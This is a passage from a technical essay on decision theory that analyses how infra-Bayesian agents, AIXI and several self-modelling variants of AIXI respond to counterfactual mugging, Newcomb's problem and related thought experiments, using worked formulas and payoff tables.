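Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because the payment on heads depends on the agent's policy for tails, and tails has a probability of 0.5 in both environments, whatever the policy. If the prediction were wrong, the agent would therefore have a 0.5 chance of receiving the infinite reward, which makes its expected reward infinite. Nesov's stipulation that the coin is deterministic does not change this, because 0.5 is the probability the agent assigned to tails before the toss. For a logical coin, Kosoy suggested an extension in which the agent treats a computer as part of its environment and learns about mathematics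 by running programs on it.

Her example of a problem that does not qualify is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The small box holds $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. Even if the agent would do so, there is a possible environment in which Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both and leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full and cannot prove Omega wrong, so no infinite reward removes this environment from consideration. In the worst case, the agent therefore gets at most $1,000. An agent that would take both boxes also gets $1,000 in its worst case, so the rule does not favor the policy that earns $1,000,000 when Omega predicts correctly.

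A little noise solves the problem. Suppose there is a small chance that the large box will be full whatever Omega predicts. The agent then has some chance of exposing a wrong prediction, which is enough to make the expected reward infinite and rule out the bad environment. The agent could also add the noise itself by sometimes acting at random, as learning algorithms often do to explore. Another option is to give the impossible branch an infinitesimal probability. Kosoy described both of these remedies as a little hacky.

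The same boundary exists in counterfactual mugging if we let the probability of tails be *t*. For any *t* above zero, an infinite reward rules out environment B for an agent that would pay. When *t* is zero, Omega never asks for money, so the prediction is never tested, and in the worst case Omega has predicted refusal and gives nothing whatever the agent's policy. The theory uses an infinite reward because any finite reward would be too small for some *t* above zero. If *t* were one in a thousand, for example, the reward for proving Omega wrong would have to be almost $10 million to keep the full value of paying.

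### How updateless a learner can be

Kosoy leans towards accepting the failure in the transparent version, though she calls the question debatable. She argues that an agent can be "too updateless". An updateless agent is supposed to follow its best policy even after an observation that its assumptions had completely ruled out. She argues that this makes no sense for a learning agent, which has to discard any hypothesis that ruled out its latest observation and act on the hypotheses that remain.

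This follows from the update formula. If every member of a hypothesis gave the observation zero probability, the first term in the brackets is zero for every action. Only the constants remain, and they are the same whatever the agent does next, so the hypothesis no longer affects the agent's choice.

Kosoy illustrated the point with an example from infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory with slightly different limits. Omega fills a box only if you would take one box after seeing a green light, but the light is always red. A fully updateless agent has a policy for green and would stick to it if the light turned green. Kosoy's agent might instead conclude that its beliefs about the situation were wrong. A critic replied that a good learning agent ought to solve such problems anyway. Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible but did not offer a proof.

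Her argument does not count against paying Omega, since neither A nor B treats tails as impossible. It does affect the case of No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent has one hypothesis for Omega's world and another for No-mega's. Omega never appears in No-mega's world, so nothing there can test a prediction about how the agent would answer Omega. In the worst case, No-mega has predicted that the agent would pay and gives it nothing, whatever its policy. No-mega's world therefore adds zero to both options, and the agent pays Omega even if it considers No-mega much more likely. UDT-AIXI would refuse once the probability of No-mega reached about one third.

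The result is different if a single hypothesis covers both beings, with a probability of meeting each and one prediction that both act on. Meeting Omega can then reveal that the prediction was wrong, so the agent weighs the two offers as an updateless agent does, and the limit of about one third returns. The two versions have the same beings, offers and probabilities, but differ in whether the agent believes that the beings' predictions must agree.

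Swindlers matter either way, because the agent does meet them and lose $100. If Omega and swindlers are separate hypotheses, the limit on the swindlers' weight is the same as for an updateless agent when No-mega is absent.

### Objections to the construction

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. One reader objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, yet he does not choose his policies on that basis. Kosoy replied that the agent still has a prior over hypotheses, and one of these can limit the probability of a stroke. A hypothesis under which everything is lost whatever the agent does has no effect on its choice, since it adds the same amount to the value of every option.

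Another reader asked whether the best case would work as well as the worst case. For counterfactual mugging, it would. If proving Omega wrong brought an infinite loss, and the agent judged each policy by its best environment, paying would still be worth $4,950 and refusing $0, so this problem gives no reason to prefer the worst case. Kosoy prefers it because it offers a guarantee that the best case doesn't. If the real world belongs to one of the agent's sets, and the agent's hypotheses are learnable, then after enough time to learn, the agent can expect at least the reward it planned for.

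The infinite reward has attracted more suspicion. A critic argued that it is an artificial device for deleting the cases in which Omega is wrong, and that one might as well cross them out by hand. On this view, infra-Bayesianism returns the answer that someone built into it. Kosoy told Filan that she had first added the reward ad hoc, but that it later followed from the theory. If the agent's hypotheses can include empty sets of distributions, an empty set represents an event that cannot happen, and the lowest value in an empty set is infinity by mathematical convention. The agent therefore needs only a way to express that something is impossible, and does not have to imagine receiving an infinite reward.

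This answers the complaint that the reward is arbitrary. The other half of the objection is still partly right, because someone has to declare that Omega cannot be wrong, as Nesov did when he posed the problem. But crossing out cases by hand requires a designer who knows which cases to remove. Kosoy's version puts the same information into a hypothesis that an agent could hold alongside others and come to favour through experience. Omega is never wrong, so defying it never brings an infinite reward, and no observation will contradict the hypothesis.

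It is less clear where the hypothesis would come from. Kosoy assumes that the agent's prior already includes it. She said that if such an agent plays the same pseudocausal game many times, its average reward will approach that of the best updateless policy. Nesov's agent, however, meets Omega only once. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), an outside review of the mathematics, describes the general guarantees that anyone could then prove for infra-Bayesian learners as "pretty weak", but the approach as promising.

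Someone who would refuse to pay Omega can also object to the constant. One reader did not see why an agent that has seen the coin should still defer to its past self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. She added that the aim is to design learning agents, and that a learning algorithm is judged from the standpoint of its prior. This is a good reason for a designer to include the constant, but it is not a reason for someone like DiGiovanni, who has no designer, to pay.

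### The first working version

Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because their notation is out of date. Gelb's series includes a post on formalising problems like Newcomb's, which she lists in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). The theory existed mainly as mathematics until 2026, when Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent. It stores hypotheses as sets of weighted distributions with constants, updates them by the infra-Bayesian rule and picks the policy with the best worst case. It handles only *stateless* problems, in which earlier actions do not change the situation the agent faces next.

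To check the program, the researchers gave it hypotheses with a single member and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four slot-machine problems. The two behaved identically, as the theory predicts. The researchers then tested how much the worst-case rule helps when an agent's prior is badly wrong. One of two arms paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm could also lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

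| Risky worlds | Agent | Median reward lost, compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents' figures are for the version that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because it was cautious, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided a disaster when most worlds were risky, but it gave up a steady amount of reward when most were safe.

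The test closest to counterfactual mugging was Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor's accuracy is α, raising the agent's probability of taking one box by p adds 10(2α − 1)p dollars to its expected winnings from the opaque box and subtracts p dollars from those from the transparent box. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that point. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also found the best policy in Death in Damascus, where a predictor tries to be wherever the agent goes, and in a coordination game.

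The researchers did not test counterfactual mugging. In the Newcomb runs, they gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and did not update its beliefs. The agent did update in the slot-machine runs, but those had no predictor. An agent facing Omega's request has to update on tails and take account of the prediction in the same decision.

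## Is the update to blame, or the kind of hypothesis?

If AIXI refuses to pay Omega because it updates, then an AIXI that did not update should pay. Suppose we remove only the update. The altered agent still uses Hutter's programs and the universal prior, but it scores complete policies before its first cycle, picks the best one and follows it throughout. This agent does everything that AIXI does, so it also refuses to pay.

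### Planning once or choosing step by step

Hutter gives two definitions of the best agent for a given prior. One picks the policy with the highest expected reward over the agent's whole life, before the agent has observed anything. The other picks each action in turn, conditioning on the agent's history so far. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the two definitions lead to the same actions, including under the universal prior, so Hutter treats both as descriptions of one agent.

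Suppose, for example, that it rains on 30% of days, carrying an umbrella costs you $1 in inconvenience, and getting wet costs you $5. You look outside before you leave. Taking the umbrella only when it rains costs 30 cents a day on average, compared with $1 for always taking it, $1.50 for never taking it and $2.20 for taking it only on dry days. The best plan made in advance is also what you would decide after looking, because leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day doesn't affect how wet you get on a rainy one.

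Hutter leaves the proof to other works, but it is short. Take a policy π and a history *h* that can occur under it, meaning that π takes the actions in *h* and that the programs that would respond with the perceptions in *h* have some weight. Let π′ be a policy that differs from π only in what it does at *h* and afterwards. Every program then belongs to one of two groups:

- **Programs that contradict *h*.** With such a program, the agent's history departs from *h* at some point, and π and π′ take the same actions both before and after that point. The program receives nothing but those actions, so it outputs the same rewards for both policies.
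- **Programs that fit *h*.** These output the same rewards for both policies until *h*, and can differ only in later cycles.

When we subtract the value of one policy from that of the other, the programs that contradict *h* cancel out. Only the later rewards of the other programs remain:

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = W_h \left[ F_h(\pi') - F_h(\pi) \right]$$

Here *V* is a policy's expected total reward under the prior, *W<sub>h</sub>* is the combined prior weight of the programs that fit *h*, and *F<sub>h</sub>* is the expected future reward after conditioning on *h*. Since *W<sub>h</sub>* is positive, both sides have the same sign. If the agent could do better at *h* by its updated beliefs, it could also do better by its prior. So a policy that is best by the prior already does what an updating agent would do at *h*.

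Conversely, the step-by-step agent's policy is best by the prior. If we start with a policy that is best by the prior and replace its choices with the step-by-step agent's, working backwards from the last cycle, then by the same equation no replacement lowers the total.

The result leaves open which action either agent picks when several are equally good, and what a policy prescribes after actions that the policy itself would never take. These are the only exceptions under the universal prior, because for every finite sequence of perceptions, some program stores it and therefore gives it some weight.

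The fixed lifetime does matter. Hutter also considers agents that look only a certain number of cycles ahead, and their plans can change from one cycle to the next. Imagine a prize that the agent can take once and that grows by a dollar each cycle. An agent that looks two cycles ahead always plans to take it in the next cycle, so it keeps waiting for as long as the prize grows. It departs from its earlier plans because the end point of its planning moves, not because of Omega or updating.

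### The heads reward as a constant

In counterfactual mugging, *h* is the history that ends with Omega's request, so the programs in which the coin lands heads contradict it. These programs give an agent the same reward on heads whether or not it would hand over $100 on tails. A program can reward AIXI on heads for something it did before the toss, such as signing a contract, but changing only the answer to Omega's request doesn't change that earlier action.

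Let *c* be the average reward on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth *c*/2 − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth *c*/2, so refusing is better by $50 for any value of *c*.

Suppose AIXI considers two heads programs of equal length. One stores the prediction "will pay" and gives $10,000, while the other stores "will refuse" and gives nothing. Then *c* is $5,000, paying is worth $2,450 and refusing is worth $2,500. The agent that plans everything in advance gives heads its full weight of one half and still plans to refuse.

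Nesov's story violates the proof's assumption that programs contradicting *h* output the same rewards for both policies. Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do at *h*, so the heads branch no longer cancels out. The proof fails differently in the counterfactual blackmail described by Soares and Fallenstein, where the policy determines whether *h* occurs at all, because the researcher releases the virus only if the AI would pay. They observe that conditioning is usually the best policy. It is always the best policy in Hutter's class of environments, but their example lies outside that class.

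### Four combinations

We can now separately vary the kind of environment and the point from which the agent judges its options. In an *ordinary* environment, outputs depend only on the actions the agent has taken, as in Hutter's programs. In a *policy-dependent* environment, Omega pays $10,000 on heads exactly when the agent's policy is to pay on tails. We derived the table from these definitions, using a fair coin and setting *c* to $5,000 for the ordinary environments.

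| Environments | Judged | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | After conditioning on tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Ordinary | From the prior | $2,450 | $2,500 | Refuse |
| Policy-dependent | After conditioning on tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Policy-dependent | From the prior | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |

AIXI is in the top row. Removing its update moves it to the second row, and giving it policy-dependent hypotheses but keeping the update moves it to the third. It pays only if we make both changes.

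The same calculation also covers agents that fall between the rows. Let *h* now stand for the weight that an agent still gives to heads when it decides, and let *d* be the share of that weight held by environments in which the reward depends on its answer. The rest of the heads weight pays the same amount either way and cancels out. The advantage of paying over refusing is then

$$10{,}000\,h\,d - 100\,(1 - h)$$

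The benefit of paying contains the product of *h* and *d*, so it vanishes if either is zero. Conditioning on tails sets *h* to zero, and Hutter's choice of programs sets *d* to zero. An agent that keeps *h* at one half pays if *d* is above 1%, so it does not have to be confident that Omega can read its policy. (This leaves out beings like No-mega, whose payments would count against paying.)

### What AIXI's framework rules out

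Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, traces AIXI's unusual position in such problems to this restriction on its environments. Hoang divides an agent into Emma, who forms beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Dan, who makes the decisions. Emma can estimate the expected reward given each possible decision, but she is never completely certain what Dan will do.

Hoang proves that in some problems Emma must expect Dan to choose badly. Suppose Dan has to pick one of three boxes, and Emma thinks he will pick the first with probability 50%, the second with 30% and the third with 20%. Omega has the same information as Emma, and puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of one third or less, which is the second. Emma can work this out, so she would like Dan to pick the second box, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that he won't. If she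 gave that box a probability of more than one third, the prize would be in a different box. With *n* boxes, the chance of a bad choice is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI. In AIXI's framework, the expected reward for an action is the same however likely AIXI was to take it, so Omega cannot move the prize in response to that likelihood. More generally, as Hoang explains in a footnote, the environment's outputs given the past and the latest action cannot depend on AIXI's policy, which is why *c* is a constant in the mugging.

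The footnote adds that AIXI's expected reward is therefore linear in its policy, when we treat a policy as a set of action probabilities. In the mugging, if *x* is the probability of paying on tails, the expected reward in an ordinary environment is *c*/2 − 50*x*, which is linear. But linearity does not show that an environment is ordinary. If Omega pays on heads in proportion to *x*, the expected reward is 4,950*x*, which is also linear. In the ordinary environment, *x* affects the reward only on tails, while in Omega's it affects the reward on both heads and tails.

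Hoang does not present this escape as a strength, and relays the objection that the restriction makes AIXI unrealistic, since others can study an agent that is part of its world and exploit what they learn. This objection concerns what AIXI can believe about its surroundings, and it would apply equally to an AIXI that never updated.

### Newcomb's problem needs only one of the changes

Hoang's treatment of Newcomb's problem shows that an agent can update on everything it observes and still favour one box. In this version, Omega has all of Emma's data and more, and starts from the same prior. It estimates the probability that Dan will take one box and then fills the opaque box with that probability. Let *p* be Emma's own probability that Dan takes one box and σ² the variance of Omega's estimate as Emma sees it, which measures how much Omega's extra data might move the estimate away from hers.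 With *r* in the transparent box and a possible *R* in the opaque one, Emma prefers one box if and only if

$$\frac{r}{R} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose Emma thinks Dan is equally likely to take one box or both, and expects Omega's estimate to be either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The variance is then 0.16 and the right-hand side is 0.64. With the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the left-hand side is 0.001, so Emma prefers one box. If Dan takes one box, she thinks the opaque box is full with probability 82%, so it is worth an expected $820,000. If he takes both, the probability is 18%, and the two boxes together are worth an expected $181,000.

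Omega could have much less insight. If its estimate were either 52% or 48%, the right-hand side would be 0.0016, which is still enough. If Omega knows nothing about Dan that Emma doesn't, the variance is zero and she prefers both boxes.

In counterfactual mugging, Emma would not favour paying even if Omega knew Dan perfectly, because after tails no payment that depends on Omega's prediction is still to come. So if AIXI prefers both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it is reasonable to blame its hypotheses alone. The same explanation is not enough for the mugging, because an agent with better hypotheses will pay only if it also stops updating.

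### Is the usual explanation false?

The claim that AIXI refuses because it updates is false if it implies that AIXI would pay without updating. A version of AIXI that plans once and never updates takes exactly the same actions, so it would be odd to blame the refusal on updating.

The claim is better supported if it means only that updating is enough to produce a refusal. The agent refuses in both rows of the table where it conditions on tails, whatever its hypotheses. But it also refuses in both rows with ordinary environments, whether or not it conditions on tails. When both causes are present, the refusal is what philosophers call overdetermined, meaning that either cause would have been enough without the other. An explanation that names only the update is therefore true but leaves out the role of ordinary environments.

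It becomes fully true of a repaired AIXI whose hypotheses can respond to its policy. One way to build such an agent uses Hutter's assumption that the possible actions, the possible perceptions and the agent's lifetime are all finite. A deterministic policy is then a finite table of instructions. With two possible perceptions and a life of ten cycles, the table has 1,023 entries. Suppose each program receives this table on an extra input tape, along with the agent's actions. A program in which the coin lands heads can then look up the entry for "tails, please pay $100" and output $10,000 if the entry is to pay, or nothing if it is to refuse.

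For the repaired agent, the update does make the difference. If the agent conditions on tails, it still refuses to pay, because conditioning eliminates the heads programs whichever table they receive. Without the update, it pays if programs that look up the right entry have enough of the weight on heads and no rival offers outweigh them.

The repair also keeps the clear meaning of "what if" that is lost in UDT-AIXI, because the agent can test another policy by running each program with a different table. The drawback is that the design gives the environment the policy, whereas a predictor inside a real world would have to work it out.

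Conditioning is also harder to define for the repaired agent in problems like counterfactual blackmail. If the agent has seen the virus and then considers a table under which it refuses to pay, a program with a careful researcher predicts that the virus would never have appeared. Whether that program fits the agent's history therefore depends on the table, so the agent's definition has to specify which table it uses when it eliminates programs. The mugging avoids this difficulty because Omega tosses the coin and asks for money on tails whatever the agent's policy is.

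The two-environment model under *Where do selfish values come from?* could describe either the original agent or the repaired one, because it does not specify whether the heads environment can depend on how the agent would respond to tails. If it can, the model describes the repaired agent, and the update causes the refusal. If it cannot, the model describes the original agent, for which paying was not the better plan even before the toss.

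### How the disagreement changes

A defender of updateless decision theory can accept that updating is not the only obstacle. On this view, AIXI has two faults. It cannot properly represent a being like Omega, and even if it could, updating would make it ignore the heads branch. UDT-AIXI removes both faults because it uses world programs that contain the agent and scores policies by the prior. Turning off the update, the fault people usually name, therefore achieves nothing unless the hypotheses also change.

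DiGiovanni thinks a conditioning agent is right to refuse, so he would not call the update a fault. The repaired agent in the third row has accurate beliefs about Omega and still keeps its $100, which is what he recommends to an agent that had no chance to commit. But he also has a reason to want the better hypotheses, because an agent needs them to judge what a commitment is worth. If an AIXI that gives equal weight to the two stored predictions were offered Nesov's contract before the toss, it would expect an average of $5,000 from heads without signing. It would therefore value its unsigned position at $2,500 and pay at most $2,450 for the contract. If Omega correctly sees that an unsigned AIXI would refuse, the contract is worth $4,950. AIXI would avoid undervaluing it if its experience had already favoured the program that stores "will refuse".

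If the hypotheses are ordinary environments, AIXI's response does not depend on how the weight is spread over programs, as those who doubt that the response is well defined had argued. Under Nesov's stipulations, refusing does better in every program that remains after the update, and bringing back the eliminated programs adds the same amount to both options. The doubt is well founded for an updateless agent with policy-dependent hypotheses, because no one can say whether *d* is above or below 1% without knowing the prior in detail. The commenter who raised the doubt also remarked that updating on the statement of the problem has to be "stipulated away" even for simpler agents. The bottom row of the table does this by having the agent take Omega's rules as given but judge its policy as if it had not yet heard the result of the toss.

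The table assumes an agent that averages over its environments, so it does not cover infra-Bayesian agents, which take the worst case. Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems for which people had invented updateless decision theory, which they never fully formalised. An infra-Bayesian agent pays Omega after updating, and both environments in its hypothesis are ordinary, since each contains a fixed prediction. The agent's policy determines which environment is the worst case, so the reward on heads in its calculation varies with its policy, although neither environment responds to the policy by itself.

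The constant in its update then preserves the value of heads after the coin has landed tails. An agent that averaged over the same two environments with equal weights, but without the infinite reward for proving Omega wrong, would value paying at $2,450 and refusing at $2,500. Adding the constant to AIXI's update wouldn't change its choice either, since the constant would be the same for both actions.

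## Do universal agents that model themselves pay?

AIXI refuses to pay. It is not among its own hypotheses, so none of its programs can compute how it would answer Omega. But modelling itself is not enough on its own to make an agent pay. Hutter has co-written papers on three kinds of agent that model their own actions, and all three refuse once they have seen tails. Modelling themselves gives these agents more to condition on, and might let them recognise Omega's prediction as a fact about themselves, but they still condition on tails. We derive these verdicts on counterfactual mugging from the papers' formulas, while the verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma come directly from the papers.

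### Actions as evidence about a hidden state

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) adapts CDT and EDT to agents that act and observe in cycles. In its model, the environment has a hidden state that may contain information about the agent, such as what a predictor has found out. The agent's probability model μ covers the hidden state, the percepts and the agent's own actions. The hidden state influences both what the agent does and what it perceives, so the agent's actions are evidence about that state.

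Suppose the agent has history *h* and is considering action *a*, after which it will follow policy π. Its value is

$$V^\pi(h, a) = \sum_{e} P(e)\left[u(e) + V^\pi(h, a, e)\right]$$

where *e* is the next percept, *u*(*e*) is its utility, and the calculation continues until the end of the agent's life. EDT has two natural extensions and CDT has one, and they differ only in the probability *P*(*e*):

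| Theory | *P*(*e*) | What the agent conditions on |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e \mid h, a)$ | Its history and its next action |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e \mid h, a, \pi)$ | Its history, its next action and what π prescribes afterwards |
| Causal | $\mu(e \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$ | Its history only; "do" marks an action imposed from outside, which reveals nothing about the hidden state |

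The two evidential agents act differently in one of the paper's examples. A parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent that may later meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent reflects that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

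The history *h* appears in every row of the table, so even the policy-evidential agent takes everything it has observed so far as given. It uses a whole policy as evidence, which sounds close to what an updateless agent does, but that policy covers only what it will do from now on.

### Looking into the box

The problem in the paper that most resembles counterfactual mugging is "Newcomb with Looking", in which the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Everitt and colleagues calculated what each policy is worth before the agent has done anything:

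| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The policy-evidential agent values looking and then taking one box at $990,000, because being an agent that takes one box is evidence that the box is full. But once it has looked and seen the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so it would take both. The theory allows only *time-consistent* policies, which choose the action with the highest value at every history. The agent therefore chooses not to look, and takes one box.

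Everitt and colleagues say that a decision theory should be judged by whether it wins. They think an agent wins here by being indifferent to looking and taking one box, even if it can see that the box is full and that it is leaving $1,000 behind. The same standard would seem to favour paying Omega, though counterfactual mugging is not one of the five problems on which they compare the theories.

### Omega's prediction as a hidden state

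An agent facing Omega cannot avoid learning the result of the toss, because Omega reports it. The problem fits this model if the hidden state is Omega's prediction, which is equally likely to be "pay" or "refuse" and is right 99% of the time. The coin is fair, and on heads Omega pays according to the prediction. The agent has the same two actions in every cycle, including after heads, where they have no effect and are equally likely.

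After tails, the agent loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, whatever Omega predicted, so it refuses under all three theories. For an evidential agent, paying would be strong evidence that Omega had predicted payment, but after tails that prediction earns the agent nothing.

The policy-evidential agent would prefer to refuse even before the toss. These are the probabilities it gives to each outcome when it conditions on a plan:

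| Plan for tails | Heads, predicted "pay" | Heads, predicted "refuse" | Tails, predicted "pay" | Tails, predicted "refuse" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 25% | 25% | 49.5% | 0.5% | $2,450 |
| Refuse | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 49.5% | $2,500 |

Planning to pay raises the probability that Omega predicted payment from 50% to 74.5%, but the whole increase falls in the tails branch, where that prediction earns the agent nothing. This happens because the paper has the agent condition on its actions agreeing with its policy. If the coin lands heads, the agent never answers Omega's request, so a heads history agrees equally well with either plan. In Newcomb with Looking, by contrast, the agent chooses between one box and two whether the box is full or empty, so its plan is evidence in both cases.

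The plan would make a difference on heads only if the agent conditioned on being *disposed* to pay on tails, which is a fact about the agent that holds however the coin lands. Before the toss, paying would then be worth $4,900 and refusing $50. After tails, the agent would still compare −$100 with $0 and refuse.

The policy-evidential agent can also favour paying for a bad reason. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10% chance that it would pay on tails, and Omega's prediction is almost always right. Conditioning on a plan to pay then lowers the probability of tails from 50% to about 17%, because few tails histories contain a payment. Conditioning on a plan to refuse raises it to about 64%. Before the toss, the agent therefore values paying at about $817 and refusing at about $357, although its plan has no influence on the coin. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar trick, in which an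 agent tries to make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. They answered that most such policies are not time-consistent. This one isn't either, since the agent would refuse when tails came up.

A contract helps these agents, as it helps AIXI. In another of the paper's problems, an agent about to face Newcomb's predictor can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The evidential agents decline because they will take one box anyway. But they would refuse to pay Omega after tails, so in counterfactual mugging they need a contract too. If Omega's payment depends on whether the agent signs, signing is worth $4,950 before the toss, compared with $2,500 for not signing.

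Everitt and colleagues regard neither CDT nor EDT as the final answer to how an agent inside its environment should choose. They describe updateless decision theory as an attempt at a better answer, but one that nobody had yet managed to formalize explicitly.

### Joint AIXI

The sequential theories leave open where the model μ comes from. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an agent that gets it from a universal prior. AIXI's programs receive its actions from outside and predict only its percepts. The hypotheses of *joint AIXI* predict actions and percepts together, as a single sequence that the same rules generate. If *ν<sub>i</sub>* is one of these hypotheses and *w<sub>i</sub>* its prior weight, joint AIXI predicts its next percept by

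$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_i w_i(h, a)\, \nu_i(e \mid h, a), \qquad w_i(h, a) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h, a)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(h, a)}$$

and chooses its actions by

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid h, a)\left[r(e) + V(h, a, e)\right]$$

where *r*(*e*) is the reward in percept *e*. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's past percepts well, as in AIXI, but also if it predicted the agent's past actions and the action now under consideration. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory.

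Suppose joint AIXI has just seen tails and has two hypotheses of equal weight. In one, the agent pays with probability 99% and Omega would have given it $10,000 on heads. In the other, the agent refuses with probability 99% and Omega would have given it nothing. When joint AIXI considers paying, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 99%, so it believes it would almost certainly have won the money on heads. But it still refuses, because both hypotheses predict that it loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. As with AIXI, a hypothesis that also describes heads affects the choice only through what it predicts after tails.

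Joint AIXI would not pay even if it chose its whole plan before the toss. Wyeth and Hutter note that its prediction of the next percept does not depend on the actions it intends to take later, and they call the rule arguably short-sighted for this reason. The expected reward on heads is therefore the same whether the agent plans to pay or refuse on tails. The percept probabilities extracted from the joint model form an ordinary environment, in which a plan to refuse is better by $50.

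### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter's own results concern learning. Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail as a model of an agent inside its world, but had not proved it. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so no hypothesis correctly describes the sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about those actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

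In one example environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. A person would notice this rule within a few cycles. Yet for some sequence of actions, which must be uncomputable, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on the right reward, and the probability it assigns to the complete record of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's predictor avoids this failure because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses and keeps at least its initial share of the weight whatever actions the agent takes.

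The failure depends on the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than one, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one at every step lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself.

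None of this explains the refusal, because a joint AIXI that learned perfectly would know that paying after tails costs $100 and would keep the money. Wyeth and Hutter leave updateless decision theory outside the scope of their paper, which they consider a more extreme departure from AIXI than the one they analyse.

They recommend another design, *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built so that the agent's hypotheses could include the agent itself. These hypotheses are programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that use the same oracle. We can therefore use reflective AIXI to test directly whether AIXI refuses to pay because it is missing from its own hypotheses.

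Reflective AIXI's prior includes a program for the heads branch that can run the agent on the input "tails, please pay $100" and reward it accordingly. This program models Omega much better than any of AIXI's programs. But it computes what the agent really does, which does not change when the agent considers a different plan. If the agent is one that refuses, the program pays nothing on heads under either plan. The agent therefore values refusing at $0 and paying at −$50 before the toss, and at $0 and −$100 after tails. It refuses both times, and it correctly predicts that Omega will foresee this. The accurate model does help the agent value signing a contract at the full $4,950, unlike an AIXI that gives equal weight to both predictions.

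### Agents that learn about others from themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also put actions and percepts into one model, but their interest is in how such agents treat each other. Their agents form beliefs about *universes*. A universe describes the agent and its surroundings together, including any other agents. The agent averages its universes into a single model ρ, and updates their weights both when it acts and when it perceives something. It then follows a policy that satisfies

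$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi'}}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \;\middle|\; h\right] \quad \text{for every history } h$$

Here *t* is the current cycle, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the reward in cycle *k*, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. In ρ<sup>π′</sup>, policy π′ supplies the actions and ρ supplies each percept, given the history and the latest action.

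The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows how an agent can learn about others from its own actions. The agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An ordinary agent defects, because that earns one more point whatever the other player does. An agent that knows it faces a copy can reason that if it cooperates, it is in a universe where the copy cooperates too, so it would get 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

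The agent can cooperate without being certain that the other player is a copy. Cooperating gains a point against a copy and loses a point against anyone whose choice is independent. So if the agent's choice is not evidence about which kind of opponent it faces, the agent cooperates when it gives copies more than half the weight.

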